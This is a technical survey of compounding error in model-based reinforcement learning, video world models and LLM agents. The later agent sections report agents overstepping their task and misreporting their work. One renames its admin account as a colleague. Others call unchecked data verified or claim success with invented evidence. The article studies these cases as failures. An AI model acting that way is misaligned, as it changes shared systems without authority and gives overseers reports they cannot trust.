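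The direct test is to train a policy in the model, run it in the real system, and compare the predicted reward with the actual one. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, ran this test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The predicted and actual rewards were closely correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. They attribute this to the short rollouts they used in training, which give a policy few chances to rely on the model's mistakes.

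### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), the method Janner and colleagues propose, separates task length from rollout length. The robot acts in the real environment (itself a simulator in these experiments), and the algorithm stores every state the robot visits. It then picks stored states at random, rolls the learned model forward *k* steps from each, and trains the policy on the resulting data. Many short rollouts therefore cover a 1,000-step task, and no prediction is more than *k* steps from a real state. Janner and colleagues trace the idea to Dyna, a 1990 system that in effect used one-step rollouts.

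On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO reached after 300,000 real steps the performance that a leading method without a model reached after 3 million.

How long should the branches be? Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between a policy's real reward and its reward under the branched scheme. Apart from a constant factor, it simplifies to

γ^k·δ/(1 − γ) + k·ε

δ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the old policy, which collected the data, and ε is the model's one-step error under the new policy. Both are differences between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. Short branches keep the training data close to what the old policy would have experienced. The first term accounts for the error this causes, and the second for the error from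 relying on the model.

Adding one more step to a branch of length *k* reduces the first term by γ^k·δ and increases the second by ε, so the step is worthwhile if γ^k·δ is larger than ε. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if δ is twice ε, and 10 steps if δ is 10% larger than ε. If δ is smaller than ε, the best length is zero.

Nobody knows the model's error under the new policy in advance, so Janner and colleagues first replaced it in their bound with the error under the old policy plus 2δ. Each model step then always adds more error to the bound than it removes, and the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. They later measured how quickly a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. Error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, and with these measured rates the bound could support rollouts longer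 than zero steps.

The theory justified limited use of the model, but the rollout lengths in the experiments were chosen for each task. Some tasks used one-step rollouts throughout, while others started at one step and increased to 15 or 25 during training. On Hopper, increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps worked best, although a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet these produced worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. An error curve can therefore rule out lengths at which the model is too inaccurate, but the best length also depends on how the policy uses the predictions.

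Branches can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that if rollouts stop immediately and nothing accounts for later rewards, the theoretically best policy is short-sighted. MBPO avoids this with a learned estimate of all future reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the model covers only a short window around states the agent has visited, and the learned estimate covers the rest.

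### Stopping where the models disagree

A fixed rollout length is the same for every starting state, although a model may be reliable for hundreds of steps from one state and only two from another. MBPO already trained an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different samples of the data. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) changed MBPO to use this disagreement to estimate where the model is reliable and vary the rollout length with the state.

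*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules to decide when to stop a rollout. A rollout ends if the uncertainty caused by the model's lack of data is too high at a single step, or if the total of this uncertainty over all steps so far exceeds a limit. The second rule catches rollouts in which every step looks acceptable but the small errors add up. The paper reports substantially longer rollouts than earlier methods of this kind, with leading performance on common robot simulations.

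Ni and colleagues removed the fixed limit on rollout length, in a setting where the policy learns only from recorded data. Their rollouts stop when disagreement among 100 networks exceeds its maximum in the training data, or when the episode ends. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Stricter stopping rules lowered the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks from 80 to 45 when rollouts stopped at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, and to 23 at the 90th.

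The cause was the learned estimate of later reward, which was far too optimistic for unfamiliar actions. With γ = 0.99, this estimate has 95% of its weight after a 5-step rollout but less than 8% after 256 steps. Short rollouts therefore reduced the model's error but relied more on the reward estimate, whose error was larger. Most earlier methods for recorded data also penalise unfamiliar actions, which limits this optimism, but Ni and colleagues had deliberately dropped that penalty.

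Ni and colleagues' results show that the right rollout length depends on what takes over when the rollout stops, not that long rollouts are better in general. The best competing method averaged 84 on the same 12 tasks, and the gap was much wider on a set of maze tasks, at 29 against 65. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each task by checking performance in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for someone who has only recorded data.

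Disagreement also misses mistakes that networks share because they were trained on the same data, for instance if a sensor was miscalibrated in every recording. Their predictions will then agree, and the rollout will continue.

### Training for accuracy over many steps

Most of these models learn to predict one step, although their users want predictions many steps ahead. A *multi-step loss* trains the model on whole rollouts instead. In *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues, 2019), the agent takes a series of actions in the real environment while the model predicts their results without seeing any new observations. A second network compresses the real and predicted sequences into one list of numbers each, and training reduces the distance between the two lists. Sodhani and colleagues report better performance on seven robot-control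 tasks and four Atari games.

A model can also predict a whole sequence at once, so that no predicted state becomes the input for the next. The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a diffusion model of this kind with one-step models. Policies trained with the one-step models got clearly worse as the simulated horizon grew from one step to five, which the book attributes to compounding error.

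*Latent dynamics models* predict latent states, which are short lists of numbers that an encoder produces by compressing observations. The model therefore doesn't have to predict every pixel or sensor reading at each step of a rollout. PlaNet, published in 2019, planned its actions in this latent space, and the Dreamer agents train their policies there. Each prediction in a latent rollout is still an input to the next, so errors can still compound.

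Rao and colleagues combined a latent model with a loss computed over 20 steps. After 60 steps, its rollout error was 1.4 times its one-step error, compared with 2.4 times for direct prediction. The average position error was 8.80 metres with direct prediction and 5.56 metres with the latent model. The latent model's error fell to 1.43 metres when they built basic equations of motion into the part that converts latent states back into positions and angles. The same equations reduced a different latent model's error to 1.53 metres, so most of the gain came from known physics. Equations of motion can be built in only where they are known.

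### Replanning after each observation

Rao and colleagues flew their drone with model predictive control, which replans after every new observation. Each time, the controller compared 512 possible action sequences. On five outdoor courses, its average tracking error was between 0.24 and 0.45 metres, compared with 0.39 to 0.61 metres when it used the direct prediction model. These figures are not comparable with the simulated rollout errors, but they show that a controller can still fly a drone using a model with poor long rollouts if new observations keep replacing the model's predictions.

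Computing time limited the planning horizon here. Comparing 512 sequences, each 20 steps (one second of flight) long, took about 10 milliseconds on the drone's computer, the most its control loop allowed. Other planners' horizons are often less well justified. Lambert and colleagues observed in 2022 that most planners of this type looked 20 to 30 steps ahead, and that few researchers had checked how accurate their models were that far ahead.

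Observing more often does not always improve results. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) studies policies that learn from demonstrations and carry out several actions before observing again. Measures that reduce compounding errors shifted the best interval between observations only modestly. They should have made it best to observe after every action if these policies succeed because making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. It mattered more whether the demonstrator's actions depended on the current state alone or also on earlier events. Compounding played a large part only with the smallest data set, 100 demonstrations, where a policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time.

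### Where the comparison with deployed agents fails

Branched rollouts are an early worked example of limiting how far a system relies on its model. The biggest obstacle to setting review points for an LLM agent in the same way is the difference in starting points. Every branch in MBPO starts from a state that the environment really produced, whereas a purchasing agent continues after a review from whatever its earlier actions left behind, including any wrong orders. A review restores a true starting point only if the reviewer corrects the agent's beliefs and either repairs the environment or returns it to a saved state.

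Janner and colleagues could look for the right rollout length by training policies with rollouts of 1, 200 and 500 steps and keeping whichever setting worked best, because a failed attempt wasted only computing time. A company can run such trials in a test environment, but hardly with real suppliers and real payments.

LLM agents have no ready equivalent of ensemble disagreement either. The networks in an ensemble learn from different samples of the data. Someone could ask an LLM the same question several times and compare the answers, but they will probably agree if they all draw on the same outdated price list in the agent's context.

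The comparison makes agents look worse than they are in one respect, because they can look up a doubtful fact in the middle of a run. We therefore can't use a simulator's error curve to predict how many steps an LLM agent will take before it goes wrong. Predicting that requires comparing the agent's own beliefs with its environment during a run.

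## Measuring drift in video world models

An engineer can check a drone model against a recorded flight, but a video world model is harder to check because no footage exists of a street it invented. Researchers therefore look for *drift*, the gradual departure of a long rollout from the true state or, if that is unknown, from the rollout's own earlier content. They usually report horizons in seconds or minutes of generated video.

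### How small flaws turn into drift

Most of these models are autoregressive diffusion models. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. The autoregressive version makes a short chunk of video this way, guided by the earlier chunks and, in an interactive model, by the user's key presses. It then adds the chunk to its history and starts on the next. To keep the amount of computation per chunk constant, many models use only a sliding window of recent history. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the video game Rocket League with a two-second window.

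In the simplest training method, the history consists of real frames. During a rollout, it consists of the model's own frames, which may have slightly too strong colours or blurred edges. The model never learned to continue from such frames, so the next chunk comes out a little worse and then becomes part of the history. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and it also leads to the quadratic bound in imitation learning.

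The flaws in a video model's output mostly don't cancel out. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same half-finished chunk twice, once with a clean history and once with a history it had generated, and repeated this with different random noise. About 95% of the difference between the two predictions was the same every time. In their 50-second tests, the uncorrected model's image quality declined within 15 seconds, typically producing oversaturated frames without texture.

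### Four kinds of failure

Poor image quality is only one way for a rollout to go wrong. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, test for four:

- *Fading image quality*: colours shift, details blur or shapes break down.
- *Forgotten places and objects*: the user turns away from a door, turns back and finds a window.
- *Wrong response to actions*: the user presses "forward" and the camera also turns, or nothing happens.
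- *Broken physics*: a character walks through a wall.

Xu and colleagues tested more than ten interactive models on rollouts of 10 to 60 seconds. As rollouts got longer, visual quality declined, most models followed actions less accurately, and memory deteriorated most sharply. No model did reliably well on all four qualities the study measured.

Image-quality scores can miss the last three failures because they rate each frame separately, so a sharp picture of the wrong room scores as well as one of the right room. This may not matter much to someone watching a video, but an agent that trains or plans inside the model needs the right room. If the model lets a simulated robot pass through walls, the policy may learn to do so, which is an example of model exploitation.

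The scores can diverge widely as videos get longer. *Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Self Forcing, a well-known video model from 2025, on VBench, a standard set of video tests scored out of 100. When video length increased from 5 to 60 seconds, the model's quality score fell from 85 to 77, while its score for matching the text prompt fell from 81 to 51. The long videos still looked fairly good but no longer showed what the user had asked for.

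Failed videos can still score well on some measures. One method that Wang and colleagues tested scored 94.5 out of 100 for smooth motion because almost nothing in its videos moved.

### How researchers measure drift

The simplest measure compares image quality in different parts of a rollout. *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average score of the whole video from the average of its first fifth. This understates the decline because the whole-video average includes the good opening. If quality falls steadily from 70 to 30, for example, the measure gives 16 rather than 40. Comparing only the start with the end misses a collapse in the middle if the picture later recovers. Xu and colleagues therefore compare quality in a window that slides along the whole rollout.

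*Return-to-place tests* measure memory. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns or moves the camera away from a scene and brings it back, up to three times in one rollout. It compares every return with the same opening view, so gradual changes show up even when each one is small. Across nine models, memory got worse with successive returns.

A mismatch can come from inaccurate camera movement rather than forgetting. If the camera turns 90 degrees away but only 80 degrees back, the view will differ even if the model has preserved the room perfectly. Zhou and colleagues still found a decline when they counted only returns to the correct camera position.

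A frozen scene would pass these tests, so Zhou and colleagues added 60 cases in which something should change while the camera is elsewhere. For instance, a burning candle should be shorter when it comes back into view. The model HY-WorldPlay scored best on all seven measures of static memory, but it started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show.

*Action-following tests* work backwards from the video. Xu and colleagues estimate the camera's movement in each group of four frames, infer which keys would have caused it, and compare them with the keys actually pressed. Checking only the overall path is less strict, because a model that doesn't respond to one key press and then moves the camera too far on the next can still end up in roughly the right place.

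Hu and colleagues trained a detector to recognise which of nine Rocket League controls a player was using, then applied it to generated video. A score of 1 means the actions are as recognisable as in a faithful copy of real play. A model that predicted compressed frames scored 0.91, and two models that predicted pixels directly scored 0.61 and 0.49. A second detector estimated the positions and speeds of the cars and ball from the model's internal signals, and Hu and colleagues compared these estimates with the game's records. This comparison tests the physics directly but requires an environment that records its true state.

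*LongForcing* (2026), a paper from October, defines a *time to first drift*. The definition needs a detector that gives each moment *t* of a rollout a score g(t) between 0 and 1, based only on the video so far, and a threshold γ. The time to first drift is then

τ = the first t at which g(t) > γ

and the probability that τ ≤ H is the share of rollouts that have drifted by horizon *H*. For someone deciding how long to trust a model, this is more useful than an average score. It can show, for example, how soon a tenth of all rollouts have failed, even if the typical rollout lasts much longer.

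The result depends on what the detector measures. If it measures only colour, a rollout in which the door becomes a window will never count as drifting. *LongForcing* uses τ in its theory, but its experiments report an average drift score relative to the first five seconds of each video. Half of this score comes from a learned estimate of how much people would like the picture, and half from three measures of colour artefacts, so it is weak evidence about memory or physics.

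### Remedies

*Diffusion forcing* gives each frame in a training clip its own random noise level. The model learns to continue from partly corrupted earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them. Some developers also add a little noise to the earlier frames during the rollout.

This extra noise did not help in two tests with 50-second videos. Po and colleagues found that it increased the drop in imaging quality from 7.3 to 12.3 points. Wang and colleagues measured drops of 11.3 points without it and 12.1 with it, a difference within the margin of error. The noise likely didn't help because it is random and doesn't resemble the model's own errors, which are mostly systematic. MIRA uses diffusion forcing and stays stable for much longer, but it learned a single game from 10,000 hours of play, so its rollouts probably reach fewer unfamiliar scenes.

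*Self-forcing* trains a video model on its own rollouts: the model generates a whole clip during training, using its own earlier frames as history. A teacher model that processes the whole clip at once estimates how the clip differs from realistic video, and training reduces that difference. Training conditions then match those the model will run under later, but only for the length of the training clip, often about five seconds, so training can't correct failures that first appear after that.

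*LongForcing* extends the training clips from about 5 seconds to about 20. This raised the score for following actions in 60-second interactive rollouts from 64 to 88 out of 100. The drift score after 59 seconds fell from 65 to 49 for interactive video and from 67 to 32 for video generated from text. But training on 10-second clips produced an action score of only 56, lower than with 5-second clips. Longer training clips also require more memory and computing time, though the finished model runs as fast as before.

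DAgger relies on an expert's corrections, but no human expert could draw the frames that would gradually repair a degraded video. BAgger avoids the need for an expert by playing the model's own rollouts backwards. When a rollout starts from a real frame and slowly degrades, the reversed video starts degraded and ends clean. The model trains on these reversed videos, with a prompt that marks them as reversed, and learns to move from bad frames to good ones.

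Po and colleagues repeated this three times, and in tests on 50-second videos, imaging quality dropped by 3.6 points, compared with 7.3 for plain diffusion forcing. After only one round, the drop was 11.8 points, because the model overcorrected and produced washed-out colours. The researchers acknowledge that drift can still appear over very long horizons, since a few rounds may not cover all the ways a video can degrade.

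Wang and colleagues train a small add-on that predicts how the model's output would differ if its history were clean. On 50-second videos from 128 prompts, it reduced the drop in quality from 11.3 points to 1.7 without using any real video, and to about zero with 40 real clips. They also found that the corrected scenes tended to stay close to their opening and progress less, which the drift score did not measure. For an agent, a simulator in which too little happens is also inaccurate. When they applied the same procedure to Self Forcing, which already drifted little by this measure, the drop in quality rose from 1.1 to 8.3 points.

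Cycle-World adds a second, reverse model that reconstructs the previous chunk of video from the current one. If a cup has vanished without cause, the current chunk contains no trace of it, so the reconstruction fails and training penalises the failure. During a rollout, the reverse model can also adjust a chunk before it enters the history.

On 60-second videos, Cycle-World scored 82.9 on VBench, compared with 71.9 for Self Forcing. LongLive, another method designed for long videos, scored 82.6, so the gain over the best competitor was small. The gain was larger on a test of physical common sense, where Cycle-World scored 69 and LongLive 62, but that test used 5-second clips and doesn't show that the videos stay physically plausible over a minute. The method also assumes that the past can be recovered from the present, which is reasonable for a rolling ball but not for milk stirred into coffee.

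**Explicit memory.** The remedies so far improve how the model continues from its history, but they can't restore a place that is no longer in that history. A model with a two-second window has no record of a door the user passed a minute ago unless the recent frames still indicate it. Keeping the whole history solves this, but it takes more memory and computing time as the history grows.

An approach that takes less computation is to store selected earlier frames and retrieve those that show the place coming into view. Zhou and colleagues compared methods using the same model and settings, and found that combining recent frames with frames retrieved this way improved most memory scores and ran faster than using the full history. *ReWorld* (2026) describes a model with a fixed-size store that could regenerate its starting view after a 64-second trip out and back, a length at which attention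 over the full history ran out of memory.

Training data matters too, because ordinary videos seldom return to the same viewpoint. ReWorld's developers trained it on camera paths that double back, and *Sekai2* (2026) provides real-world recordings with loops and repeated views. But memory can also preserve mistakes. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a method that kept the model closer to its history nearly doubled the drop in quality, to 20.6 points, probably because the history had already drifted.

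### How long current models stay coherent

Published figures range from about a minute to 24 hours, mostly because they count different things as coherent.

| Source | Model | Horizon | What counted as coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | MIRA | 5 minutes measured | One-second stretches still resemble real play statistically |
| Hu and colleagues | MIRA | Hours observed | No sign of collapse |
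| *LongForcing* | Genie 3, HappyOyster and LongForcing's own model | 60 seconds measured | Response to key presses, and image quality |
| *LongForcing* | LongForcing's own model | Up to 24 hours sampled | Appearance of selected snapshots |
| *ReWorld* | ReWorld | 64 seconds tested | Starting view reappears after a trip out and back |

The 24-hour figure is the weakest evidence, because snapshots can't show whether the model followed commands or preserved places in the time between them. MIRA's five-minute figure comes from a proper measurement, but a rollout can look like real play in every second and still contain a ball that changes course for no reason. Rocket League is also a favourable case because the clock and score stay on screen, so the picture carries part of the game's state forward.

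At 60 seconds, *LongForcing* counted 80% of Genie 3's rollouts as controllable, compared with 97% for Alibaba's HappyOyster, 88% for its own model and 40% for the best of the other open models. Alibaba's AMAP group helped develop both the benchmark and the LongForcing model, so an independent comparison would be valuable. These percentages don't measure whether a place stays the same when the user returns.

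A stricter test is to give the model the actions of a real robot and compare its video with what happened. *WorldOracle* (2026) does this for rollouts of up to 120 seconds. On one robot, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 86 over the first 10 seconds and 63 over the full 120 seconds. The other models scored between 27 and 35 over the full 120 seconds, including one that had been second best up to 60 seconds. Each score covers the whole rollout up to that point, so accuracy in the final seconds was probably lower than the 120-second scores.

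This last comparison is the most informative for training an agent. It suggests that even the best model departs noticeably from reality within two minutes, although its video may look acceptable for far longer.

### Whether skills carry over to real robots

Training a policy in generated video can improve its performance on real robots, but the gains vary. *WoVR* (2026) reports tests on two robot arms, with 30 trials on each of three tasks per arm. WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies inside a video model, raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points on one arm but by only 3.4 on the other, whose movements are noisier. The smaller gain is about three extra successes in 90 trials and could be due to chance. *WoVR* suggests that the policies had learned partly from false events in the generated video. It reports strong transfer to both arms with its own method, which is designed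 to limit this problem.

Conventional simulators have errors too, so a video model can drift and still be the better choice for training. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that policies trained in a learned video model did better in real use than policies trained in SIMPLER, a conventional robot simulator.

A video world model's training data has to fit the robot. In *WorldSample* (2026), a general video model predicted poorly for the target robot until the developers adapted it using that robot's own runs, which included failures and recoveries. Training only on recordings of successful demonstrations was less useful, presumably because a policy in training makes many mistakes that a demonstrator never would. *WorldOracle* found that accuracy fell as the test setting moved further from the training data.

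The evidence on rollout length is less direct. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes a robot video model that accumulated errors more slowly after training on its own rollouts, but still got worse at longer horizons. A policy trained on the late part of a long rollout therefore learns from less accurate simulated events. A drift curve can't show how soon this reduces success on a real robot, because only some errors affect the task. To find out, a developer would have to train policies with several rollout lengths, as Janner and colleagues did in simulation, and run each on the real robot.

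## Checking whether an LLM agent's beliefs still match its environment

Errors in an LLM agent's beliefs are harder to see than those in a video world model, which are visible in the frames it generates. The agent's beliefs appear only indirectly, in what it writes and does, and a false belief can lead to many steps that look sensible. Checking whether the beliefs are still true requires comparing them with a record of the environment. Researchers have done this in artificial tasks, where they know the correct belief at every step, and in the logs of longer, more realistic runs.

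### Keeping a running total

In the simplest test, the agent has to keep track of only one belief, a number. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge because the dictionary was in its context, and no plan because the words it received determined what to do next, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

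All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the p^t law, this corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. That is well below the accuracy on the first turn, so the models were becoming less accurate as the runs went on.

The decline could come from the length of the context or from self-conditioning, in which errors in a model's earlier answers lead it to make more. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. If the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 must come from length. Any further loss as the share of errors rises comes from self-conditioning. The researchers found both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had nearly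 perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct, so size largely solved the problem of length, but even the largest models were affected by self-conditioning.

"Thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, were largely unaffected. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than continuing a pattern, and because the model's earlier reasoning is no longer in the context, so it reasons about each turn afresh.

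A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The stable accuracy therefore shows that old errors did not cause new ones, but it does not show that the model found and corrected the old ones.

In a second experiment, the models received many words at once and had to add them up in a single answer. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without reasoning first could handle no more than six. These models date from 2025, and their successors can probably handle more.

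Newer work suggests that thinking has not removed the problem everywhere. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10% to 20%. The new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check eliminated the effect. This may differ from the running-total result because a model can ignore a single wrong number but may follow a whole line of failed reasoning again. The log of an agent's run looks more like a failed line of reasoning than a single wrong number.

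A model's reliability from a clean start also only partly predicts its reliability after mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each spatial reasoning problem with and without earlier errors in the conversation. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

To estimate how common self-conditioning is in agents, Sinha and colleagues searched a collection of annotated failures for agents that kept repeating their earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on text-based household tasks. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

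A wrong belief can also persist without causing any further mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to write down how many it had processed so far and say whether it had seen the record before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. Serval then changed one count in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, every run returned to the right number within two steps.

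The count was also fragile, going wrong in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. Without the added text, the count stayed perfect, but the model's hazard rate for errors in recognizing earlier records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Checking one belief is therefore a poor test of the others.

### Correct next steps from an incoherent map

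Most beliefs are more complicated than a count, and an agent's next step can be right even if its beliefs are wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

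In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, only on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

To test whether the models had learned a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues compared different routes to the same intersection. The directions a taxi can take from an intersection do not depend on how it got there. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. A model trained on random walks through the city did best, with 0.50. The map implied by that model's directions still contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

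An incoherent map did little harm until the model was forced off its chosen route. The researchers tested this by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, which they counted as a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were detours. As in imitation learning, a model trained only on the best routes has no examples of how to continue from unusual positions.

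These were small, specialised models, but Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in LLMs. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two descriptions of the same situation alike.

### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide range of long goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions.

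They measure the length of a goal by its *depth* *n*, the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Someone who can give the agent different goals and observe its choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

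√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be achieved. A competent agent tends to pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices can be used to estimate the underlying probabilities. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Agents that achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

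The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. If an action has a side effect 1% of the time, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which exceeds the side effect's probability of 0.01. The agent could behave as if the side effect never happened and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

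The taxi results are consistent with the theorem. A taxi ride has only one sub-goal, reaching the destination, however many turns it takes, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for goals with a single sub-goal (depth 1). The theorem would apply only if the model could plan routes through many specified stops in a given order, which Vafa and colleagues did not test. A required stop away from the shortest route is much like a detour, so the shortest-route model would probably have done badly on such a test. The theorem also implies that an agent with an inaccurate world model must do poorly on some goals with many sub-goals, even if its results on ordinary goals look excellent.

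The theorem is also about how the environment works in general, while most of the beliefs in an agent's context are about the environment's current state. It assumes that the agent can always see that state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can see only in part. But an agent that knows how its environment works can still be wrong about its current state. For example, it can know that deliveries take several days and still wrongly believe that a particular order has arrived. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof shows only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

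### Where errors enter in failed runs

Wang and colleagues traced errors in 95 failed multi-agent runs back to where they began. In multi-agent systems, several LLM agents share a task, for example with one directing others that search the web or write code. The researchers had Claude, an LLM, read each log in full and fill in a 38-field form. The fields included the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, how the resulting error spread, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and how the agents responded. Claude had to cite a specific place in the log for every step it named.

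Faults occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the fault around step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. In 42% of the faults, the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, it invented a fact or a result, and in 11%, it misread or dropped an observation.

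In 72% of runs, the logs contained evidence against the error. In most of these runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For instance, one agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

When the agents did respond to a problem, they typically replanned their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

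No human checked a sample of the labels behind these figures, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records it completed. The researchers left one of the 96 out of the results. The timing has some outside support. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of that mistake in 59% of these and earlier in most of the rest. The agents did not cause every failure. In 26 of the 58 logs from one system in the source collection, a content filter stopped the directing agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

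More seriously, a sample of failed runs can't show whether agents ignore just as much evidence when they succeed. Nearly all the runs also took place in isolated test environments where no action affected a shared system.

### The renamed account

Wang and colleagues also describe a run, separate from the 95, in which an agent did change a shared system. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

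The agent, logged in to the chat as an administrator, opened the user settings and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed the message to Alex, and waited for an answer. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

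Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. One changed the account name and the other sent the message. From then on, the agent acted on the belief that Alex had received its question. Two observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent responded to neither. Each report that it was still waiting would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, so someone who read only the latest report would have had no reason to step in.

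A reviewer could have exposed the mistake by asking the agent who had received the message and checking its answer against the chat log. Telling the agent to keep trying would not have corrected its false belief.

### Successful and failed coding runs compared

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that includes successful runs, which the sample of 95 lacked. It examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks; 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. The agents combined seven models, mostly from 2025, with three sets of tools. An LLM drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled its final labels.

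The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and its first visible sign appeared around step 16. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent made no successful correction. These are observed patterns, so they don't prove that recovery was impossible.

The most common cause, in 31% of failures, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment. In one run, an agent's `cd` command into a code repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It spent about the next 16 steps building a website in the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, which was 21 steps after the mistake. Printing the name of the current folder would have revealed the mistake immediately.

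Errors were common in successful runs too, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one. Successful and failed runs contained error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because for failed runs the researchers counted only responses before the point of no recovery, which often came within a step or two of the decisive error. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the repair rate matters at least as much as the error rate.

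An agent's final report is a poor substitute for checking the environment. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success citing evidence it had invented, usually after the run had become unrecoverable.

### Orders that had not arrived

False beliefs can do more damage when an agent has to manage something for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages. Each agent started with $500, ordered stock from suppliers by email, set the prices, had a helper program fill the machine, and paid a $2 daily fee.

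Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine models, finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

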